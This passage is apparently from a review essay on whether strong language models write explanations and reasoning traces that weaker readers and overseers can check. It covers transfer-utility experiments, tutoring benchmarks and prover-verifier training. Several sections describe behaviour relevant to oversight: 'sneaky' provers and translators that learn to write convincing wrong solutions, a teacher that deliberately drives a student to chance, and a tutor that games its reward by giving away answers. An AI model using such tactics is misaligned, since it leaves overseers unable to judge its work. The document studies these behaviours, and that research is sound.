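The small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, had only about 4 billion and 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On their own, they answered between 20% and 27% of the questions correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve on the multiple-choice tests. The formula doesn't subtract this unaided accuracy, so a score of 45% is not a gain of 45 points.

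### Accuracy and transfer utility

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the highest average accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th in first-order transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, so an accurate model can write useful traces. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, so more accurate models tended to write less useful traces.

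The mathematics results from Roytburg and colleagues show that explanation quality is only loosely related to problem-solving ability. Lengths are in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Model | Correct answers | Average trace length | First-order transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 748 | 35.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% |
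| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 2,377 | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89% | 2,092 | 41.6% |
| Magistral Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 610 | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 593 | 39.1% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 79% | 1,318 | 40.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 52.8% |

The correlation of −0.39 overstates the pattern among models because it is calculated from 36 separate points, one for each model on each test. The 12 models averaged 83% accuracy in mathematics but only 50% in science. The small models did better with the science traces (about 55%) than with the mathematics traces (about 45%), perhaps partly because they could guess on the multiple-choice science questions. This difference between the tests makes the correlation more negative regardless of how the models differ. Ranking the models separately on each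 test, using the published scores, gives correlations of about −0.25 in mathematics, −0.13 in science and −0.06 in logic. With 12 models, none of these is clearly different from zero. The published margin of error for the −0.39 is narrow, but it accounts only for the sampling of traces, not for the choice of models.

Some of the accuracy figures are also poor measures of ability. The researchers cut every model off at 8,192 tokens. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on the science questions and got only 29% of them right, so it probably often hit the limit. QwQ-32B scored 40% in mathematics, half as much as two other models of the same size, which suggests a problem with the token limit or the answer format. Both models ranked near the top in transfer utility, so if their accuracy figures understate their ability, the correlation is too negative.

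Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of ability more clearly, because a developer usually trains them in similar ways. The GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families each include a larger and a smaller model, giving nine comparisons across the three tests. The larger model was more accurate in eight of them, but its traces were more useful in only four, and the difference in transfer utility was never much more than four percentage points. In mathematics alone, the most and least useful of the 12 models were 26 points apart. A family's style of reasoning therefore seems to matter much more than its models' ability.

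### Length and early answers

Longer traces were more useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer utility. This is partly because the measure gives the small model half of each trace, so it gets more text from models that write longer ones. Half of an average mathematics trace is about 290 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1,080 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, the overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility hardly changed, at −0.37. But the rankings of models in mathematics and science changed considerably, with correlations of only 0.41 and 0.44 between the original and length-adjusted rankings.

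A weak reader may benefit from a long trace, even a repetitive one. Kimi-K2-Thinking repeated itself more than almost any other model, and a person in a hurry would probably prefer GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but the small models may have needed the repetition or the extra steps that came with it. Cardiologists' explanations left out a great deal and still taught students well, but those students could connect what remained to things they already knew, which a model with a billion parameters may not be able to do.

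Kimi-K2-Thinking's first place also depends partly on revealing the answer. When the researchers removed every portion in which the correct answer had already appeared, it fell to sixth in mathematics, ninth in science and fourth in logic. OpenReasoning-32B, which was eighth in overall accuracy, came first in all three subjects. GPT-OSS-120B was last in mathematics and science and eighth in logic, so its poor result is not due to stating the answer only at the end.

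Removing those portions somewhat strengthens the case against capable models. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility becomes about −0.5 in both mathematics and science but stays almost zero in logic. The doubtful accuracy figures for OpenReasoning-32B and QwQ-32B contribute heavily to the two negative correlations. Within families, the gap between larger and smaller models stays about the same.

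Copying does not explain all of the benefit. The researchers also tested traces that had led the strong models to incorrect answers. The small models scored 33 percentage points lower on average with these, but they still reached the correct answer more often when the trace came from a model whose correct traces were useful. Before the mistake, those traces presumably contained sound steps that a small model could build on.

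Stronger readers gave similar rankings. On 151 mathematics problems, Phi-3-Mini scored from 49% with the least useful model's traces to 75% with the most useful model's. Llama 3.3 70B, which could solve far more of the problems alone, scored from 62% to 85%, and its ranking of the 12 models correlated at 0.92 with Phi-3-Mini's. So the finding isn't limited to the smallest models. But all of these readers are language models, and humans could find different traces useful.

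A more basic objection to using these results to test premise 3 is that a reasoning trace is not an explanation written for a reader. GPT-OSS-120B might have written something much clearer if someone had told it that a model with a billion parameters would have to continue its working. The experiment therefore shows what a weak reader can do with text that a strong model wrote for its own use. That matters if overseers rely on traces, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could explain itself on request.

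Training seems to explain the results better than the idea that models misjudge their readers. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models, which score outputs during training, and found that the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility when they compared only problems that all 12 models had solved. Training against such scores would not reward a model for making its traces useful to a weaker reader.

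### Catching errors in a trace

An overseer often has to judge a trace rather than continue it. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models whether traces were correct, then checked whether traces from models with high transfer utility were easier to judge. They focused on precision, the share of traces flagged as wrong that actually were wrong. Some of the wrong traces contained natural mistakes on problems that most of the strong models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the others by inserting an error into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

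In mathematics, transfer utility correlated with Phi-3-Mini's precision at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Controlling for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48. In the logic puzzles, the correlation for planted errors was 0.82, or 0.73 after controlling for length. In graduate-level science, the same control reduced the correlation for planted errors from 0.77 to −0.09, so length accounted for all of it.

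The difference probably comes from what a reader can check. A small model can redo a line of algebra that the trace spells out, but it cannot use the trace to confirm a chemistry fact it has never learned. Phi-3-Mini barely beat chance at judging the science traces, regardless of their source. Adding detail would not help much if the reader couldn't check the added claims either.

A monitor with high precision raises few false alarms but can still miss most errors. Phi-3-Mini flagged 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural mistakes in mathematics but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. This gap is weak evidence that capable models with terse traces are harder to monitor, because GPT-OSS-120B failed only 4% of the mathematics problems, so its mistakes probably came from harder problems than those of other models. The gap was much smaller for errors planted in traces on a largely shared set of problems,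 where Phi-3-Mini caught 77% of those in GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 88% of those in Kimi-K2-Thinking's.

For another monitor, OLMo-3-7B, transfer utility had almost no relation to the share of natural mistakes it caught. In mathematics, it caught only 23% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural mistakes, despite that model's high transfer utility, but 80% of Gemma 3 27B's. The results are also correlations across a dozen models, so they don't show that training a model to write more useful traces would make its errors easier to catch.

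### Learning from a strong reasoner's traces

A weaker model can also train on a stronger model's traces, a process developers call distillation. Roytburg and colleagues cite Li, Yue and colleagues' *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) to support the claim that the quality of a trace strongly affects what a smaller model learns from it. If small models do struggle to learn from stronger models' traces, the traces may be missing steps, or the small models may lack the capacity to learn from even a complete trace.

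Two models can have almost the same accuracy but produce reasoning traces that differ widely in transfer utility, even when one learned from the other. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill, one of the 12 models in the transfer experiment, on reasoning from its much larger model R1. R1-Distill's average accuracy was 68%, close to R1's 70%, so a moderately large student (32 billion parameters) can learn a great deal from a strong reasoner. But R1-Distill's traces ranked tenth in transfer utility, while R1's ranked third.

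Distillation is a demanding test of teaching but a poor model of oversight. An overseer sees one explanation of one piece of work, while a student model typically trains on many thousands of examples. Patterns that are baffling in a single example may become clear across thousands. A student model can also learn to imitate the answers without learning to judge them.

### Tutors that solve problems and tutors that give hints

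AI tutors are closer than traces to what premise 3 describes, because they write for a reader they know is a learner. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on solving school mathematics problems and on replying to students who had made mistakes. It measured scaffolding, which is support that helps students take the next step themselves. A small scoring model compared each reply with a human teacher's, and each tutor's score was the share of comparisons it won.

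Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized mathematics model, solved 88% of the problems but won only 6% of the scaffolding comparisons. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google trained for education, solved 94% and won 64%. The researchers describe a trade-off between knowing the subject and teaching it, but most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two scores is slightly positive, at about 0.2.

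Three general-purpose Llama models provide a cleaner comparison. The models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters solved 60%, 70% and 91% of the problems, respectively, and had scaffolding scores of 64%, 61% and 63%. The larger models were much better at mathematics without being noticeably better or worse at this kind of teaching.

For some models, instructions mattered more than ability. GPT-4o won 50% of the comparisons when Macina and colleagues asked it to respond as an experienced and caring teacher, and 82% when they told it to nudge students, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them. The same change raised the mathematics model's score only from 6% to 7%. GPT-4o could already teach in the way the scoring rewarded but did not do so by default, much as GPT-5 gave better difficulty labels when researchers told it to respond as a weak student.

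The scoring method limits what the apparent trade-off can show about oversight. The researchers trained the scoring model to prefer questions and hints, and to mark a reply down if it contained part of the solution. This makes sense when a teacher wants a student to work something out, but an overseer checking a medical recommendation or a proof needs to see the solution rather than a guiding question. A reply that clearly set out every step could therefore lose the comparison even if it was what the overseer needed.

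Other parts of the benchmark are closer to what an overseer needs from a conversation. If she misunderstands a step, the model must find her mistake. On a task that required locating a student's first mistake, the three Llama models scored 0.41, 0.29 and 0.56 in order of size, where 1 is perfect. Another task required models to reach the right answer after a conversation in which a student had proposed a wrong one. Llama 3.1 70B did this only 19% of the time, although it solved 91% of problems alone. GPT-4o, which was about as good at solving problems, did it 84% of the time. A model that can solve a problem alone can therefore still fail to reach the right answer when the person it is helping is confused.

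In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) used criteria that gave more weight to ordinary explanation. Ten models wrote short tutorials on school science questions with pictures, and GPT-4o, playing a student, rated them from 1 to 5 for clarity, logical order, suitability and encouragement to think. CogVLM2 solved 97% of the questions but scored 2.3 as a tutor, while GPT-4o mini solved 82% and scored 4.7. The researchers conclude that a tutor must be able to solve the problems, but that this is not enough.

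They also suspect that some models had seen the test questions in training. If CogVLM2 had memorized answers, its 97% would overstate its ability, and its failure to explain them would be unsurprising. Qwen2-VL, the only family with two sizes of the same generation, scored 1.7 as a tutor with 2 billion parameters and 4.1 with 7 billion, so ability may help a good deal at the bottom of the range. The ratings need some caution because GPT-4o, which assigned them, gave its own tutorials the highest score, and it judged how good a tutorial looked without having to learn from it.

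### The same student with different teachers

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested premise 3 more directly, using questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. The student was always Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. Each teacher had a conversation of up to 30 turns to explain the topics a question covered, but did not see the question. The student answered the question before the lesson and again afterwards, with access to the conversation.

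Without help, the student's accuracy on 166 mathematics questions was 60.5%. Lessons from each of the 11 teacher models raised it by between 6.0 and 7.6 percentage points. The gain was 6.0 points when the student's own model was the teacher, 7.1 with either GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 7.6 with the best teacher, Qwen3-235B. Among the Qwen models, the gain rose with size, from 6.0 to 6.7 to 7.6 points, but the difference between the smallest and largest gains is equivalent to fewer than three of the 166 questions.

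Most of the benefit came from giving the student a list of the relevant topics, without any teaching. In Li and colleagues' test, the list alone raised the student's accuracy by 4.4 points, and lessons added a further 1.6 to 3.3 points. A small student may have little more to gain from instruction in topics already covered in its training. If so, the test would be a weak measure of how well the teachers explained them.

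Teachers did worse when given worked examples. GPT-5's gain fell from 7.1 points to 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.6 to 3.3, and Claude 4 Opus's from 7.1 to 2.7. All three gains were smaller than the gain from the list of topics alone. In the conversations the researchers examined, teachers with examples tended to set them as exercises and correct the student's mistakes, and spent less effort on the underlying ideas.

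With GPT-5 as the teacher, the student's accuracy in the other six subjects rose by 4.9 points in history and 3.2 in politics but fell by 0.6 in biology, 2.6 in geography, 3.1 in physics and 5.7 in chemistry. Much of the harm seems to have come from telling a small model which topics to think about, rather than from poor teaching, perhaps because the student then tried to apply those topics where they didn't fit. The list of topics alone had lowered accuracy by about 5 points in both physics and chemistry. Compared with the list, GPT-5's lessons raised accuracy by 2.1 points in physics and lowered it by only half a point in chemistry.

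These results count against the claim that explanations get worse as the gap between explainer and reader widens. The gap was zero when Qwen2.5-7B taught itself and large when GPT-5 taught it, and the larger gap did no harm in mathematics. The results also give little support to the hope that much stronger models would be much better teachers. However, the teachers covered general topics from a syllabus, while an overseer needs an explanation of a particular piece of work, which may contain steps that appear in no textbook.

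### Ratings by people and evidence from human learners

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models replied to students' mistakes, using 2,444 replies from 296 conversations. Human annotators had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made clear what to do next.

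Larger models generally received higher ratings than smaller ones, and the best came close to the experts. Phi-3, one of the smallest, did about as badly as the novices. But Mistral 7B did well on all four criteria, as did Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 50 times its size. GPT-4 was good at diagnosing mistakes but weaker at telling students what to do next, the experts' greatest strength.

The models' replies were longer, more polite and harder to read than the experts', and the models less often pressed students to justify their reasoning. Longer replies did not get better ratings once the analysis controlled for other features, and more polite ones got slightly worse ratings. A capable model's explanations may therefore suffer from habits that have little to do with how much it knows. A single reply could also meet all four criteria without teaching the student anything.

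Evidence from human learners is much scarcer. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 77 assessed teaching quality in some way, but only ten measured human learning, and just one measured whether students could transfer what they had learned to new material or still remembered it later. The experts' advantage over less knowledgeable people appeared mainly in tests of transfer, so the studies of AI tutors mostly omit the outcome that greater knowledge might affect most.

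Adak and colleagues answer the question in their paper's title with a conditional yes. In one five-month high school trial, students who used an AI tutor with a system that adapted the order of exercises did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed order. Another tutor made students more engaged but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading. Adak and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the teaching is structured, how engaged the students are, what the tutor is compared with and when researchers measure learning. They don't name the tutor's problem-solving ability as a factor, though this doesn't show that it makes no difference.

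The same survey suggests one reason why a more capable tutor might not explain better. Only 20 of the 88 studies had the tutor estimate what the student knew, and 14 used the estimate to choose what to do next. Adak and colleagues also cite Borchers and Shou, who found that language models changed their teaching only a little in response to students' errors. If a tutor responds so little to its student, knowing more mathematics will not change its lessons much.

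### Easier problems and harder ones

Solving problems and explaining them seem to be largely separate skills over the range these experiments cover. A model needs enough ability to understand what it is explaining, and the weakest tutors improved a great deal with size. Above that level, the Llama models' scaffolding scores stayed flat, TeachBench's lessons improved slightly at most, and larger models in the same family wrote traces about as useful as those of smaller ones. The clearest examples of accurate models that explain badly are GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces were terse, and Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers had specialized in solving problems. Developers could in principle train either model to write differently. Qwen2.5-Math's scaffolding score rose from 6% to 39% after other researchers turned it into a tutor, although it then solved fewer problems.

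This gives premise 3 only limited support. Weak readers did not do clearly worse with the strongest teachers, as they should have if the failing grew quickly with ability. But the premise requires only that the failing does not shrink, which is compatible with these results. None of the experiments separates misjudging the reader from other causes of a bad explanation, so a model could be getting better at judging its readers while its training makes its writing terser. The experiments also leave out the most capable models of late 2026, several of which did very well at keeping hidden facts out of role-play.

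These tests all compare models on the same questions, but people will use more capable models for harder work. Suppose that a reader can follow 80% of explanations of easy problems and 30% of explanations of hard ones, whichever model writes them. If 20% of the old model's problems were hard and 80% of the new model's are, the share of explanations the reader can follow falls from 70% to 40%. An overseer could therefore find models increasingly hard to understand even if the curse of knowledge isn't getting worse.

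## Training a model to explain to a weaker reader

If models explain badly because developers rewarded only correct answers, then rewarding explanations that a weaker reader can use should help, and it need not make the models worse at solving problems. Researchers have tried this with school mathematics, science questions and chess. The explanations usually improved, while the loss in accuracy ranged from large to almost none. Only one experiment tested whether people got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it used grade-school problems.

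### Rewarding only the right answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues took a model from the GPT-4 family, already trained on some extra human-written mathematics, and trained it further on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

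To measure legibility, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people and excluded four who did no better than chance. Each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from every stage of training and got no feedback on their judgments. People judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

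Forty-five seconds is very little time to read a text that solves the same problem several times, and people given ten minutes might have done much better. Still, the difficulty probably came from the reward, which was not designed with a reader in mind, rather than from any misjudgment of what readers know.

### How the prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues then went back to the original model and added a reader to the training, a much smaller model called the verifier that scores each proposed solution. The larger model, the prover, is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful solutions should be correct and the sneaky ones incorrect.

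In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions until it tends to score the correct ones higher. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it. Both models return to their starting state before the next round, and the only change is that the mixture now includes solutions from the latest prover. The next verifier is therefore trained on the tricks that fooled the previous one.

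The reward that worked best depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, −1 and −2, which average zero. If the first is correct, it earns 2. If the second is incorrect, it earns −1, because the prover has convinced the verifier of something false. The other two also earn −1, whether or not they are correct. In the sneaky role, the first two would earn −2 and 1 instead. So a helpful prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than its average attempt.

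The game aims at two properties. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, here between 0 and 1. If π is the helpful prover, the properties are

Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

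Completeness in this form requires the prover to be correct as well as convincing. Soundness must hold for every prover the same kind of model could become, including one trying to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold if and only if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then responds as well as it can.

The proof assumes that a prover could be any function from problems to solutions, but no real model can represent every such function. In practice, the researchers settled for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

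The choice of reward strongly affected how distinct the helpful and sneaky provers' styles were. When Kirchner and colleagues put a correct answer first and convincingness second, a very small model could tell the styles apart throughout training. A verifier can then score well by recognizing the style, without learning to find mistakes. With the other reward, described above, the styles were easy to tell apart in the first round but nearly indistinguishable by the last.

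### What people could and could not check

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them as accurately as the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. This is encouraging because the prover had learned to write for a small model and was never trained on human judgments.

OpenAI gives an example problem in which Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. The original model opened with "It follows that" and gave Shawna's age without showing how it got it. After five rounds of training, the prover had learned to supply the sort of step that an expert leaves out. It stated Aliya's age, multiplied it by three to get Shawna's, and multiplied that by five to get 45.

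The sneaky prover improved too. In the first round, it correctly gave Shawna's age as nine but then multiplied nine by five to get 36, an error anyone who knows the multiplication table can spot. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic was now all correct, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

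It is much less certain whether people can resist such solutions than whether they can follow helpful ones. The main study did not include the sneaky prover's solutions. An earlier pilot included them, and participants judged them less accurately over successive rounds. But the pilot had only ten participants, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could have caused the decline even if the solutions became no more deceptive to people, while practice could have hidden part of an increase in deceptiveness.

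This half of the result matters more for oversight. The main study suggests that people can learn to trust the helpful prover's legible solutions, and that this trust is warranted. That is reassuring for a model that makes honest mistakes, which resembles the helpful prover. But the same training also makes the sneaky prover good at deceiving people, and a model that is trying to mislead resembles that one. Developers would not release the sneaky prover, but it is the same network as the helpful prover, given a different instruction.

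### When the verifier is too weak or too strong

The researchers varied the capability gap by changing the size of the verifier, and measured the gap by the computing power used in each model's initial training. Verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power produced similar results. Within the range they tested, larger verifiers were generally harder to fool.

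With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to read. In answering the question about Shawna's father, one prover repeatedly said it would introduce useful notation, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A reader this limited may not be able to tell good solutions from bad ones, in which case the prover can't learn anything useful from its scores.

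Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but wrote poorly, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They cannot rule out that better training settings would have worked at both extremes of verifier size, and the human judgments for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

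The failure at one ten-thousandth gives the pessimistic argument some support, because it suggests that this kind of training fails when the gap is wide enough. But the training worked across a wide range of gaps, and it is hard to say where a human overseer would fall on a scale of computing power. The failure at the other end is harder to explain by the curse of knowledge. If misjudging the reader were the main problem, a verifier that knows what the prover knows should be the easiest to write for. That verifier was easy to satisfy, but this didn't help people, because the prover had no reason to spell out steps that the verifier could fill in itself.

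The method also requires known correct answers to train the verifier and reward the prover, so it cannot be applied directly to questions that nobody can answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they did not test this, and they trained on only one set of fairly easy problems.

### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone would bring.

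An overseer might still prefer the less accurate model if its solutions are easier to judge. Suppose she judges 90% of its solutions correctly but only 60% of the more accurate model's. Of every 100 solutions from the less accurate model, she accepts 54 correct ones and four incorrect ones, so 93% of what she accepts is right. Of every 100 from the more accurate model, she accepts 48 correct ones and eight incorrect ones, so 86% is right. The 90% and 60% are invented, and the comparison would favor the more accurate model if she could judge its solutions nearly as well.

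Developers are unlikely to accept a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy on every task, so it matters whether the loss is avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of it may be too pessimistic, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, and what helps with one may hinder the other. People usually separate the two by solving a problem on scrap paper first and then writing a clean version.

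### A separate translator

Kim and Lee put this idea into practice. They first trained a model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then made the solver's rough work easier to check. It had two roles: the faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a verifier, while the sneaky translator had access to the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

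The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and adding the translator lowered this by only 0.1 percentage points, to 56.9%. Kim and Lee also trained a single prover with a method close to the original game, and it answered only 22.3% correctly.

The translator matched the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, but it only had to copy a number, because its instructions included that answer and its reward penalized any change to it. If clear writing has a drawback, it would have to show up somewhere other than accuracy, such as in how well readers can check the result. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and their evidence that legibility improved comes from looking at samples.

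The 22.3% baseline probably also exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee used small models, and their training algorithm and instructions differed from those of Kirchner and colleagues. They stopped training the baseline after four rounds because its sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, but trained the translator for eight. They also point out that their single prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, which could be a main cause of its poor accuracy. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, so the experiment provides little evidence about a much wider gap.

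The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and a translator that must keep the solver's answer then has to write up a wrong one. In the theoretical version of the game, its reward increases with how convincing that write-up is. In the training reward that Kim and Lee used, a convincing translation of a wrong answer was penalized, but an unconvincing one was penalized more. The faithful translator therefore still had some incentive to make the solver's mistakes look plausible, and the verifier had to avoid being misled by either translator.

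### The same answer without the same reasoning

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. This is a much weaker condition than accurately reporting the solver's reasoning, as one of their samples shows.

In one problem, a librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver multiplied 42 by three to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that 42 books were borrowed yesterday and 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but gave the answer as 126.

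A reader who checks only the steps on the page will find nothing wrong with either version. The false one reads more smoothly because its answer is the last number calculated. To tell them apart, she has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition herself. Any adult could do that here, but a proof with a missing lemma has the same structure. Training against a verifier had removed a step from the original, perhaps because the verifier did not need it. One sample cannot show how often this happens, but a reward based only on the final answer and the verifier's score will not prevent it.

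Other evidence confirms that right answers can accompany bad reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and Palod (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. They trained models on reasoning after scrambling the words in 10% of its sentences. The models' accuracy stayed close to normal, even on problems unlike those in training, but none of their reasoning traces passed the check. A translator working from such a trace would have no valid argument to translate, so it would have to repeat the faulty reasoning or invent a new argument.

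An overseer could use a valid invented argument to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues nevertheless see a safety advantage in using a translator. Training a model to make its own reasoning look good might lead it to hide its intentions, whereas a translator leaves that reasoning unchanged for others to inspect.

### Teachers that model the student

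A prover could satisfy a verifier by learning one suitable style, without learning to tell what a particular reader needs. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had earlier asked whether a model could use predictions about a specific student. Their models were weak by current standards, but the design separates choosing when to explain from choosing what to say, two skills that most later work combines.

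The student answered questions that required some background knowledge, and the teacher could explain only a limited share of them. For each question, the teacher estimated how confident the student would be in the right answer with and without an explanation. It then explained the questions with the largest expected gain,

expected gain = predicted confidence with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

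The teacher based these predictions on a few examples of how the student had answered before.

Without help, the student got 58% of the questions right. With explanations for all of them, it got 63%. When the teacher explained only the 40% of questions where it expected to help most, the student got 71%. The teacher was sometimes wrong, so explaining every question led the student to change some correct answers to wrong ones. When the student reported its actual confidence, so that the teacher didn't have to estimate it, accuracy reached 76% with explanations for only a fifth of the questions, and peaked at 81%. The teacher's estimates of the student were therefore useful, but they missed much of the possible benefit.

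These figures depend on the teacher having the right answers. When it had to rely on its own answers and could explain one question in five, choosing the questions this way added at most two percentage points. A much stronger teacher, with 65 billion parameters, added as many as five points.

Tailoring the explanations made less difference. Saha and colleagues compared a teacher that had seen human explanations that corrected this student's mistakes with one that had seen random human explanations. With the stronger teacher, the student's accuracy was 2.4 points higher when the explanations were tailored, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence against the importance of premise 2, since a teacher that knew more about its reader explained only slightly better. But a few examples may not have told the teacher enough about the student.

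A teacher can also use this skill to do harm. When the teacher chose the questions where it expected its explanations to help least, and explained 60% of them, the student's accuracy fell to chance. An overseer who wants models to understand their readers better has to accept the risk that some will use that understanding against her.

### Rewarding what the student finds plausible

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, built the student into the reward. Their teacher sees both a problem and its correct solution and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. The reward has two parts,

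reward = student's grasp of the solution − λ × gap between teacher and student

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part is high if the student, having read the explanation, considers the correct solution probable. On its own, this would encourage the teacher to state the solution and stop.

The second part prevents that by comparing, at each word of the explanation, the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the possible next words. The teacher has seen the solution and the student hasn't. If a step is easy to predict with the solution but surprising without it, the gap is large and the reward falls. This is close to a direct penalty for the curse of knowledge. The formula also gives extra weight to the single worst word, so the teacher cannot make up for one confusing step by adding many easy ones.

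A comparison by Cetin and colleagues bears directly on whether bad explanations result from a model's ability or from the reward used to train it. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model either to solve problems or to explain solutions it was given, then used its output to prepare a student model for further training. Students that learned from the problem solver's raw reasoning averaged 38.6% on three tests of mathematics and science, slightly below the 40.8% they averaged with no teacher. Students that learned from the explainer averaged 50.5%. Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times as large, led to an average of 48.3%, even after other software had tidied it up.

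The reward does not account for the whole difference, because the explainer also had the advantage of seeing the solutions. Another result suggests that the model could already write good explanations, but not consistently. Before any training with the new reward, the researchers had it write 16 explanations for each problem and used the reward only to pick the best. Students who learned from these improved 90% as much as students who learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

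This is some of the strongest evidence that capable models don't have to be poor explainers. Like other work on distillation, however, it provides little evidence about a reader who sees only one explanation. The teacher also always had a correct solution. Given a wrong one, a teacher with this reward would presumably try to make each step toward it look natural, because the reward includes nothing like a sneaky role that would teach the reader to resist misleading explanations.

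### Tutors and simulated students

Reinforcement learning can also train a tutor over a whole conversation. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a tutor talk to a simulated student about a difficult mathematics problem. They rewarded the tutor according to how often the student solved the problem afterward, and subtracted a penalty if other models judged that the tutor had given the answer away or taught badly.

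| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a moderate penalty | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with a heavy penalty | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer, which is cheating for a teacher. An overseer does need to see the answer, but the result points to a problem for her too. If a model is rewarded whenever its reader ends up with the right answer, it gets the same reward whether the reader checked the answer or copied it, so the reward does not encourage checkable explanations.

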